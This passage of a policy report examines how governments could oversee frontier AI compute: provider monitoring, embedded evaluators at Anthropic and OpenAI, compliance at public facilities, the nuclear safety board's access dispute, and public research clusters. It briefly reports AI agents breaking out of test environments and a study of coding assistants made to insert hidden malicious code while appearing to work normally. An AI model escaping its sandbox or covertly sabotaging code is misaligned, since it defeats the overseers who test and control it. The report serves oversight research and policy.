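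Applied to frontier compute, these rules would stop a hyperscaler from giving its own models better terms than a rival's. But they address fairness between companies and wouldn't help a regulator learn what a model can do. A duty to serve could even hinder enforcement, unless the law let providers refuse customers whom a regulator had suspended. Separation would do more for oversight, since the developer would have to rent its chips from an independent company. But a company like Google, which designs its chips and models to work together, could lose much of the benefit of doing so.

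### When a private landlord can withdraw

SpaceX can end Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1 on 90 days' notice. This is the clearest public example of a private owner's right to take capacity back from a frontier developer. Other owners may have similar rights, but most of these contracts are confidential.

SpaceX's right is poorly suited to preventing harm. In 90 days, a developer could finish the 30-day training run in the earlier example three times. Anthropic would also still have Amazon's and Google's chips, so losing one provider wouldn't necessarily stop a dangerous project. A regulator's order to every provider would be much harder to get around.

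The right is more useful as a commercial threat. SpaceX develops competing models and could use the chips itself, although it would give up $15 billion a year in rent. Because it can give notice for any reason or none, SpaceX has some of an overseer's power over Anthropic, but it has no public duty to act if Anthropic does something dangerous.

### Objections to monitoring by landlords

The civil-liberties objection is that compute providers would be reporting on their customers to the state. Usage records can show when a company is training a new model and who is paying for it, and a government could use them to pressure companies it dislikes. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of this information, and that regulators need to know only the type of job and how much computing it uses, not its content. Their proposal covers only customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds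 of millions of dollars, so it excludes almost all customers.

That limit may not last. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, or 16-fold in two years. A fixed threshold that once covered a handful of developers will cover more and more customers unless the government keeps raising it. Public ownership doesn't solve the privacy problem either, because the state would hold the records itself, with no company in between that could insist on a court order.

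The other main objection is that a duty to monitor customers could concentrate the market. Some providers compete with the developers they supply, so the duty could give them more information about a rival and an excuse to cut it off. Compliance would also be harder for small providers. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because so few providers and customers would fall under the rules. Their argument addresses the burden on small companies but not the conflict of interest at large ones. It would be safer if providers only reported what they saw and a regulator decided whether to suspend a customer.

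Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules, and foreign governments may distrust American providers that report to the US government. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

### When the owner and the developer are one company

A compute provider is useful as an intermediary only if it is a different company from the developer, because otherwise it would be reporting on itself. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for just over half of the computing power used by the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and that their parent companies owned most of that computing power.

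Heim and colleagues say the rules should also cover a company's internal use, so that it can't escape them by not counting itself as a customer. This would close the legal loophole, but the company would still have a reason to under-report. Outsiders could check some of its figures, because the electricity supplier knows how much power a site uses and chip sellers know how many chips they have delivered.

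Meters on the chips would be a better check. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and the chip's owner might be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would take another four years to become widespread. Until then, putting people inside a company that owns the chips is the most direct way to find out what happens there.

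### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release, and such tests couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development.

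In October, Anthropic began hosting a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four.

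| Assessor and company | Access | The company's control |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Can require redactions but can't block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, tests and internal use | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Agrees the scope; METR sets priorities within it |
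| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their reasoning and selected internal tests | Approves the staff and decides on any further access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which can delay publication. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but can't publish results about it. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the whole programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

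The companies also decide how long the access lasts. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed lengths. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. But that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. In its October terms, published after Gyges wrote, Anthropic promises not to block reports, but that doesn't give outsiders the power to stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

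Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its examiners. Banking supervision also began by agreement and became binding only when legislatures wrote it into law. A legislature could do the same for AI assessors without buying any chips. Buying a cluster would get officials into the building but wouldn't entitle them to read a tenant's transcripts or question its staff.

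Anthropic's right to redact has already limited what METR could publish. Сизов reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a broader right covering any non-public information. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and to describe in general terms what was missing.

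Anthropic had removed nothing from an earlier METR review, though it could have vetoed the entire review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The earlier review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Deeper access probably turned up more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so giving assessors better access doesn't always let the public see more of the evidence.

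A British House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted version of the later report, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. American public ownership of Anthropic's clusters wouldn't have entitled the committee to the report, but a British law might have, if it required developers to give such evidence to Parliament or a regulator as a condition of doing business in the country.

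## Enforcing rules against government-owned facilities

Once a regulator has found a violation, it has to get the facility's owner to fix it. It can fine a company or, in the worst cases, withdraw its licence to operate. Both threats are weaker when the owner is another part of the government.

### Fines, closure and political appeals

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro assume that a facility obeys a rule when obeying costs less than violating it. The equipment needed to comply costs the same whoever owns the facility. But a company can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to approve higher charges or more spending.

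A public manager also has less to lose from a violation. A company that breaks the rules may lose customers and investors on top of paying a fine. A fine on a public body takes money from the same public the regulator is supposed to protect, and closure isn't a realistic threat if the body provides an essential service. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

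A public body can also appeal to politicians or the courts, and earlier research suggests it wins more often than a company would. A regulator that expects to lose has less reason to impose a penalty.

The standard example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. It resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam, lost in court, and then got an exemption from Congress. Robert Durant's 1985 case study found that the TVA also resisted the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, though Durant still thought government could learn to regulate itself. Wilson and Rachal were more pessimistic in *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), concluding that people who want more regulation may have to leave day-to-day management in private hands.

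### What happened at power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on EPA records. Their Clean Air Act data cover 2000 to 2011 and include 3,102 power plants, 11% of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them public. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 2010 to 2013 and include 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89% of them public.

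The study compared public and private facilities in the same state and year, controlling for past violations and penalties and for local poverty, income, unemployment and racial make-up. For power plants and hospitals, it also controlled for type, past inspections and whether the site was a major polluter. For water utilities, it also controlled for size, age, water source and whether the utility bought its water from a wholesaler.

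| Outcome | Average | Difference if public | Relative difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks air rules in a given year | 11% | +1 percentage point | +9% | Yes |
| Power plant or hospital is a high-priority violator | 5% | +1 percentage point | +20% | Yes |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | +0.02 | +14% | Yes |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | +0.18 | +29% | Yes |
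| Violator of air rules receives any punitive measure | – | Close to zero | −1% | No |
| Violator of air rules receives a fine | – | −5 percentage points | −20% | Yes |
| Violator of water rules faces formal enforcement | – | −3 percentage points | About −20% | No |

A high-priority violator is a facility that fails, often persistently, to meet core obligations such as pollution limits. A health violation occurs when a utility's water exceeds a contaminant limit or the utility doesn't treat it as required. Monitoring violations are procedural, such as missing a water test or reporting the results late.

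Several of these differences are small in absolute terms. Each year, about one more facility breaks the air rules among 100 public power plants and hospitals than among 100 similar private ones. Public ownership adds one health violation a year for every 50 water utilities. The gap in monitoring violations is larger, at one extra violation a year for every five or six utilities.

*Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015), a policy brief on the results, reports a 20% drop in fines for air pollution and a 3% drop in formal enforcement at water utilities, but the first figure is relative and the second is absolute. The statistical model implies a relative drop of about a fifth for both, although the water utility result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro argue that this result still counts because they have data on nearly every facility. But even with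 complete records, chance affects who breaks a rule and who gets caught in a given year. The evidence for leniency therefore rests mainly on the air pollution fines.

The evidence on violations is stronger, but it has gaps. The controls leave out a power plant's fuel and age, both of which could affect its emissions. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air analysis to other industries, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. Federal bodies owned only 15 of the 346 public power plants, while local governments owned 302, so the power-plant results are weak evidence of how a national government treats its own facilities.

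### Studies of water systems disagree

In *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, Wallsten and Kosec (2008) found that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. Three later studies, including Konisky and Teodoro's, all found a difference, but their findings varied.

| Study | Coverage | Health-related violations | Monitoring and procedural violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsten and Kosec | Every US community water system, 1997–2003 | No general difference in compliance | No general difference in compliance |
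| Konisky and Teodoro | 4,277 larger utilities, 2010–2013 | More at public systems | More at public systems |
| Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* | More than 2 million violation records | More at public systems | More at private systems |
| *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* | 52,011 systems, 2010–2013 | More at private systems | More at private systems, by a wider margin |

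An earlier version of the first study, by Kosec and Wallsten, concluded that without competition, ownership may "simply not matter much". Water systems had fewer violations when there were others in the same county to compare them with. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 paper reports several differences between public and private systems despite its conclusion, and that its results broadly match theirs after allowing for differences in method. Fu and colleagues object that the 2008 paper didn't fully control for local conditions that affect both ownership and water quality.

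The size of the systems probably explains some of the disagreement. Konisky and Teodoro left out every system serving fewer than 10,000 people, while *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* covers about twelve times as many systems over the same years and finds that the effect of ownership depends on size. Kosec and Wallsten's results reversed for systems serving more than 100,000 people. A frontier cluster is very different from a small water company, so the studies of larger utilities are the better guide, but even these agree on little.

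Fu and colleagues saw in the notes attached to the records that many private water systems had missed a required test and never made it up. They suggest that some owners accept a cheap reporting violation to avoid discovering an expensive contamination problem. An AI developer could avoid a dangerous-capability test for the same reason. If so, a private developer's clean record would be less reassuring than a public developer's record with a few reported failures.

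### Selection, mission and funding

Selection can bias comparisons of public and private owners, because governments and companies don't acquire facilities at random. A city that is short of money may neglect its water system for years and then sell it, which makes private owners look worse because the buyer inherits old pipes and a poor record. Public hospitals may have to take on work that private ones avoid, which makes public owners look worse. Controls for county income and poverty remove only part of either effect.

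The effects of ownership are also hard to separate from those of a facility's mission. A city's sewage plant has to treat whatever comes down the drain. The Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises a study by the economists Earnhart and Jacobson, who found that municipal sewage plants broke pollution limits more often than private facilities. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke them less often. The municipal plants' more frequent violations may therefore result from treating sewage rather than from public ownership.

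Konisky and Teodoro attribute public facilities' lower compliance partly to funding, since public managers have trouble raising money to comply. This would be the easiest problem to fix at a public cluster, because a legislature could set aside money for security and testing that managers couldn't spend on chips. Teodoro and Konisky's brief also recommends compliance subsidies, more transparency, stronger political leadership and better incentives for regulators. It lists privatisation too, but Konisky warned that this can reduce accountability, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*.

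### Public facilities can respond to penalties

Earnhart and Jacobson also tested whether penalties reduce violations, following 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states under the Clean Water Act from 1997 to 2016. They found that government facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator took enforcement action against them, but found no significant effect at private facilities. Regulators also took action against municipal sewage plants more often than against private facilities, whereas Konisky and Teodoro's theory predicts that regulators treat government facilities more leniently.

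This result is good evidence against the idea that public managers ignore regulators. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that non-financial pressures may motivate them. The result doesn't prove that penalties fail against companies, because the private sample was less than half the size of the public one, which would have made a modest effect harder to detect.

Elections may be one of these pressures. Bodere, Brancaccio and Kang studied California water systems from 2003 to 2022 and found less contamination where local elections were more competitive. Contamination also fell, and stayed lower, after places moved their local elections to the same day as federal ones. Voters in a local election can blame someone for bad water, but in a national election they would weigh the safety of an AI cluster against taxes, wages and other issues, and they might know nothing about it if the government kept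 the cluster's work secret.

### The nuclear weapons complex

The American nuclear weapons complex is the closest precedent for a hazardous technology run by the state. The Department of Energy owns the plants and laboratories, contractors operate them, and the department itself does most of the safety oversight.

During the Cold War, the government shielded nuclear weapons production from independent oversight to make as many weapons as possible. Workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm, according to *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group. The briefing describes Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, as the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere.

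It's hard to know how much of this harm public ownership caused. There were no privately owned weapons complexes to compare with, and secrecy and pressure to produce might have caused the same harm under a private owner. But the same department owned the sites, wanted the weapons and judged whether production was safe, so few outsiders could slow production down.

In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board makes public recommendations, and the Department of Energy has to answer them publicly, as Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* explains. The Board can't cite the department for violations. It keeps inspectors at the sites, and by law the energy secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The secretary can refuse only individuals who lack a security clearance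 or don't need the information for their work.

The department cooperated for most of the next three decades, but in 2018 it tried to narrow the Board's powers. Congress later told the two agencies to put in writing how access would work, which they did in 2022.

That agreement didn't last. The Board's January 2026 report to Congress described delays but no formal refusals. Senior officials then issued a memorandum claiming that the energy secretary could decide what fell within the Board's jurisdiction. In an April letter to the secretary, the Board replied that the law leaves that judgement to the Board. In July, the Board reported eight refusals and called its access problems the most significant in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

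The dispute has already stopped some safety work. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, the Board was reviewing the electrical testers they use on the weapons. A faulty tester could send stray electrical energy into a nuclear explosive. In March, officials stopped supplying documents while they considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction, so the Board couldn't carry out the review. At the Nevada test site, officials blacked out parts of safety reports that the Board's staff had long received in full. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access there in late November.

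The government has weakened the Board in other ways. The Board should have five members, but it has had only one since October 2025, and that member's term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Board's inspector general found that the lack of a quorum prevents the Board from using its full authority (DNFSB OIG, 2025). Exchange Monitor reports that the Board has stopped publishing its inspectors' regular reports while it works with the department on a review of sensitive documents.

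The department's own oversight has shrunk at the same time. Edwards (2026) reported in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* that in August 2026 the department revised 46 directives for its laboratories and weapons plants and cancelled four, to streamline oversight and strengthen the sites' national security work. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's inspector general whether contractors influenced or drafted the changes. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that staff cuts had reduced oversight of nuclear material security. The Board found that some weapons contractors kept working with little day-to-day federal oversight during a government shutdown.

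None of this proves that the plants have become more dangerous. In October 2025, a GAO official told The Spokesman-Review that the office had seen no evidence that safety had worsened since the Board lost its quorum. But that statement came before the refusals of 2026, which also make any decline in safety harder to detect.

### Would an outside regulator have done better?

In 1995, a federal advisory committee recommended that outside agencies regulate safety at nearly all of the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. The department tried this at a few sites with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, but dropped the idea in 1999.

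Recent events suggest that moving the weapons plants to the Commission would have helped, but less than supporters hoped. The Commission is rewriting its rules under a presidential order. In July 2026, it proposed dropping the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, according to a second letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. The Energy Department was considering the same change for its own sites, so the move might not have protected that principle from a president who wanted it gone. But the Commission published its proposal, while the department failed to give the Board the draft it had requested.

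### Sanctions for a public AI cluster

A public AI cluster in the United States could easily end up under the same arrangement. The Energy Department already owns the El Capitan supercomputer, which a contractor runs at one of the department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The Safety Board's authority covers defence nuclear facilities, not AI models trained on a computer at the same site. The department's inspector general and the GAO could investigate, but neither can order anyone to stop a training run.

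The pollution studies are only a rough guide to how managers of such a cluster would behave. They count violations of established limits at thousands of similar facilities, whereas there would be few public clusters and nobody has agreed on safe limits for AI models. The studies are better evidence of whether managers obey clear rules than of how they handle a new danger.

Fines would probably work even less well on a national government's cluster than they did in those studies. When a federal agency fines a city's water utility, the money leaves the city's budget. If a national government fined the operator of its own cluster, the money would go back to the treasury that paid for the cluster, or the operator would have less to spend on safety.

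The threat of closure may be more believable for a government-owned research cluster than for a public water utility, because nobody loses their drinking water if the cluster stops for a month. The threat becomes less believable if the armed forces or public services come to depend on the cluster, but the same is true of private clusters. A regulator would find it very hard to shut down a hyperscaler that serves millions of customers, so a private owner isn't always the replaceable company that Konisky and Teodoro have in mind.

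If a contractor runs the cluster, the regulator could penalise the contractor instead. In 1992, Rockwell, which had run the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado for the Energy Department, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. This works only if the operating contract does not let the company charge its fines back to the government.

Where the government runs the cluster itself, the law could make named officials personally responsible for certifying that tests took place, with penalties for lying. None of the studies here examines this approach. Personal liability might make officials more careful, but it could also discourage them from reporting accidents or taking the job. Punishing false statements and concealment would be safer than punishing honest mistakes.

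Outside inspectors are the most useful replacement for fines, as long as the owner can't decide what they see. The Safety Board had a strong legal right of access, but when the department refused, the board's main recourse was to tell Congress. An AI inspectorate should be able to get a court order within days and to halt a run while the court decides. It should report to the legislature. Its members should stay in office until someone replaces them, so a president can't disable it by leaving seats empty.

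Inspectors also need to be able to publish their findings without the owner's permission. Some findings would have to stay secret because they could help someone steal a model or copy a dangerous capability. But a legislative committee could receive the full report, and someone other than the owner could decide what to remove from the public version.

Courts can't guarantee compliance either, because a legislature can change the law, as Congress did when it exempted the Tellico Dam. But the TVA needed a public act of Congress for that exemption, whereas the Energy Department cut off the Safety Board's access with a memorandum.

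## What public research compute adds to oversight

A public cluster can also help with oversight of privately owned clusters, because independent researchers can use it to study companies' models. Someone has to allocate chips to people who study AI risks, and those researchers need the skills to run good tests and access to the models worth testing. Their findings then have to reach an official who can make a developer respond. Public programmes mostly publish figures on the first step, chip allocation.

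### NAIRR's growth and budget

The American programme, NAIRR, began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. It has no frontier cluster of its own. Universities, federal laboratories and companies run the machines that its researchers use, and the companies donate some of the computing time.

The pilot supported more than 150 projects in its first year, according to NSF. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in its first two years. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives about 900, probably because that figure includes educators as well as research teams.

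The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September, NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It will run a single web portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train users.

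NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered one award of up to $35 million over a maximum of five years for the resource's operations centre, or about $7 million a year. Bruch, writing for the San Diego centre, confirms the total, though Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* reported $35 million a year. The operations centre can't spend the money on research projects or on hardware for researchers' work, and it can't run competitions to choose new computing resources.

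Most of the larger sums in the news in 2026 were for things other than public research compute. In July the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science. The money will come from several agencies and pay for datasets, facilities and research awards, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Skinner reports that an NSF award of $400 million over four years will support 20 laboratories that AI can program remotely.

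NSF's $100 million programme for state and regional AI hubs pays for access to computing. Technical Education Post reports that NSF may spend as little as $40 million and expects to make about ten awards, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years. The hardware for Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, a $12 million award would buy around 340 chips if the hub spent all of it on hardware.

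NAIRR also still has no law establishing it permanently. The CREATE AI Act would do that, and the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but the bill never became law. The committee approved a new version 29–0 on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the operations centre depends on NSF's ordinary budget, as FedScoop reported, and NSF can end its funding if priorities change.

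### Which research gets the chips

Safety research started in a strong position. The first call for projects, in January 2024, was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and it listed testing and evaluation first among its goals, according to Dillon (2024). By May, safety, reliability, security and privacy together formed one of five subject areas. The other four were cancer treatment, agriculture and infrastructure, manufacturing, and the environment (University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024)).

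NSF's headline figures don't separate safety or evaluation from other research, so it's hard to tell how much of the total they make up. Of the five projects NSF chose to highlight after two years, two bear directly on oversight. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while appearing to work normally, and Northeastern University is building a service for studying what happens inside large language models. The other three concern farm pests, cancer treatment, and how well AI systems can untie knots. These projects suggest that NAIRR is mainly a science programme with some safety research, though five showcase examples aren't a representative sample.

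Getting a small allocation is fairly easy. A start-up request needs only a short description and gets an answer within two weeks, while a full request takes a three-page proposal (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). In the first call, reviewers considered whether a project fitted the theme, whether the team could carry it out and whether it needed the computing (NAIRR Pilot), but applicants did not have to show that the results would be useful to a regulator.

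Public chips make researchers less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on the government. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that publicly funded computing needs safeguards against government interests as well as corporate ones. Her concern about government has some basis. Government Executive reported that NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025, including some for research on detecting deepfakes. Kovac describes a proposed rule that would let political appointees, not expert reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said NSF awards would still depend on merit. The rule concerns grants and may not cover allocations of computing time, but a researcher with computing time and no grant would struggle to pay staff.

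### What happens after an award

An award of computing time doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including NAIRR. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't say how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Eight or nine didn't make clear whether a researcher could start work without further approval from their university.

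Lavinda, a chemist at an American university, also describes one such delay. After winning 25 places on an AI company's service for scientists, Lavinda asked the university for permission to use them, as its policy required even for free tools. After 18 days, the university had sent an automatic ticket number but no decision. This is only one case. The survey used AI models to classify the programmes' terms, and their two passes often disagreed on whether there was a clear path from award to use. The results are better evidence that programmes fail to track what happens to their awards than that many awards go to waste.

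OpenMined, a NAIRR partner that makes privacy tools for data research, learned a similar lesson. Its *Two Years In* reports that listing resources on a portal wasn't enough, because researchers needed training and continuing help. The new operations centre will provide both. NSF also planned to evaluate the pilot in fiscal year 2026, which could show whether researchers who received computing produced anything useful with it.

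### Testing a closed model takes more than chips

To run a model on a public cluster, researchers need its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, so most outsiders can only send questions to those models on machines the developer controls. The developer decides which version they see and how many questions they can ask. NAIRR has had to rely on donations even for this access. NSF lists up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic's contribution was for ten researchers working on climate change.

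Public chips help with some tests much more than others.

| What an outsider wants to know | Access needed | How much public chips help |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model help with a cyberattack? | Permission to question the model | Little, since the developer's chips run it |
| Can someone remove its safeguards by retraining it? | The weights, or a retraining service | A lot, if the tester has the weights |
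| What happens inside it when it gives a false answer? | The weights, or a view of its internal computations | A lot, if the tester has the weights |
| Did a change in training cause a behaviour? | Training data, code and earlier versions | Some, though usually only on smaller models |
| Did the developer run the tests it reported? | Internal records and staff | None |

Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric is the clearest American example of public compute making oversight research possible. It will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models using DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Few university departments could afford to run such models themselves. But the project only gives researchers this access to models whose weights it holds, which excludes those whose weights companies keep secret.

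A law could require developers to place a copy of each new model on a secure public cluster. Testers could then keep their questions secret, so a developer couldn't train the model to do well on them. But the copy would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from, and few university computing centres have had to defend anything worth billions of dollars. Testing on the developer's machines avoids that risk but lets the developer watch the tests. The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI accepted being watched and got access to unreleased models without needing public chips.

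### Britain's research machines and its AI Security Institute

Unlike NAIRR, Britain's AI Research Resource was built around machines the state paid for. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in full in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with about the same AI computing power as an H100. Cambridge has a smaller machine, Dawn, and the government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Its plans have changed before. In 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource, then committed new money the following year.

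Researchers also have to share the machines. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used interviews, a survey and simulations to work out a fairer way of allocating Britain's research computing. The AI Security Institute has an advantage because the government promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource when setting it up in 2023. Priority access could matter a great deal if a developer gives the institute a model only a few weeks before release.

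Even so, it's hard to find a published test of a leading closed model that the institute could run only because the state owned chips. Normally the developer runs the model and the institute sends tasks to it. State-owned chips are more useful for the institute's other work, such as testing open models or training small models with deliberate flaws to see whether detection methods find them. The institute's influence with developers probably comes more from its expert staff and its agreements with those developers than from Isambard-AI.

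### What 5,000 chips can do

A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents, slightly smaller than Isambard-AI, is 0.1% of the roughly five million Google held at the end of 2025. Its hardware would cost about $175 million at Colossus's price per chip, five times the NAIRR operations centre's entire budget.

If each chip again achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a little less than the 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

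| Job | Operations | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Run 141,000 tests of an AI agent | 1.4 × 10²² | 8 hours |
| Build a set of interpretability tools for small models | Over 6 × 10²² | 9 hours or more |
| Train a model like GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| Match 90 days' use of Colossus, as it was in March 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10 years |
| Match 90 days' use of 500,000 H100-equivalents | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 25 years |

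The number of tests in the table is the number of transcripts Anthropic searched after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins. The calculation assumes that each test involves 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and that the model needs 10¹² operations per token, which is about right for one that uses 500 billion of its weights per token. It also assumes that only 10% of the chips' capacity is used, because running a model is usually less efficient than training one.

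Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. The tools in the table are Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, mostly for models with up to nine billion weights. Google DeepMind reported that building them used more than a fifth as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. If the computing needed rose in proportion to a model's size, building similar tools for a model a hundred times larger would take the cluster more than a month.

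Developers rarely publish how much compute their newest models took, so the last row is only an illustration. But 500,000 H100-equivalents is less than a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The gap is also growing. At the growth rate for notable models in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a public cluster of fixed size falls behind by a factor of about five every year.

### Whether a small public cluster is enough

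The case for a small cluster is that testing a model takes far less computing than training it. Even if the tests in the table took ten times as much computing as assumed, 5,000 chips could finish them in just over three days. Researchers can also learn a lot from small models. The knot-untying project used a NAIRR start-up allocation, the kind meant for beginners, and still showed that the AI systems it tested did worse as the knots became more complex. On this view, a government that already has a few thousand chips should next spend money on staff and access to models.

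A small cluster is much less useful if a programme spreads it thinly. If 900 teams shared 5,000 chips equally, each would get five or six. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so six of them couldn't hold a model with 500 billion weights even at one byte per weight. To support scrutiny of large models, a programme has to give a few teams much bigger shares, which is awkward if it also promises access to every state.

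The case for a much larger cluster is that researchers can't learn everything they need from finished models or small ones. To find out why OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, an outsider might need to repeat part of their training several times, changing one thing each time. Some dangerous abilities may appear only in the largest models. People who have never trained a large model may also miss problems in how a company trains one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Representative Jay Obernolte, the CREATE AI Act's sponsor, fears that advanced research will happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

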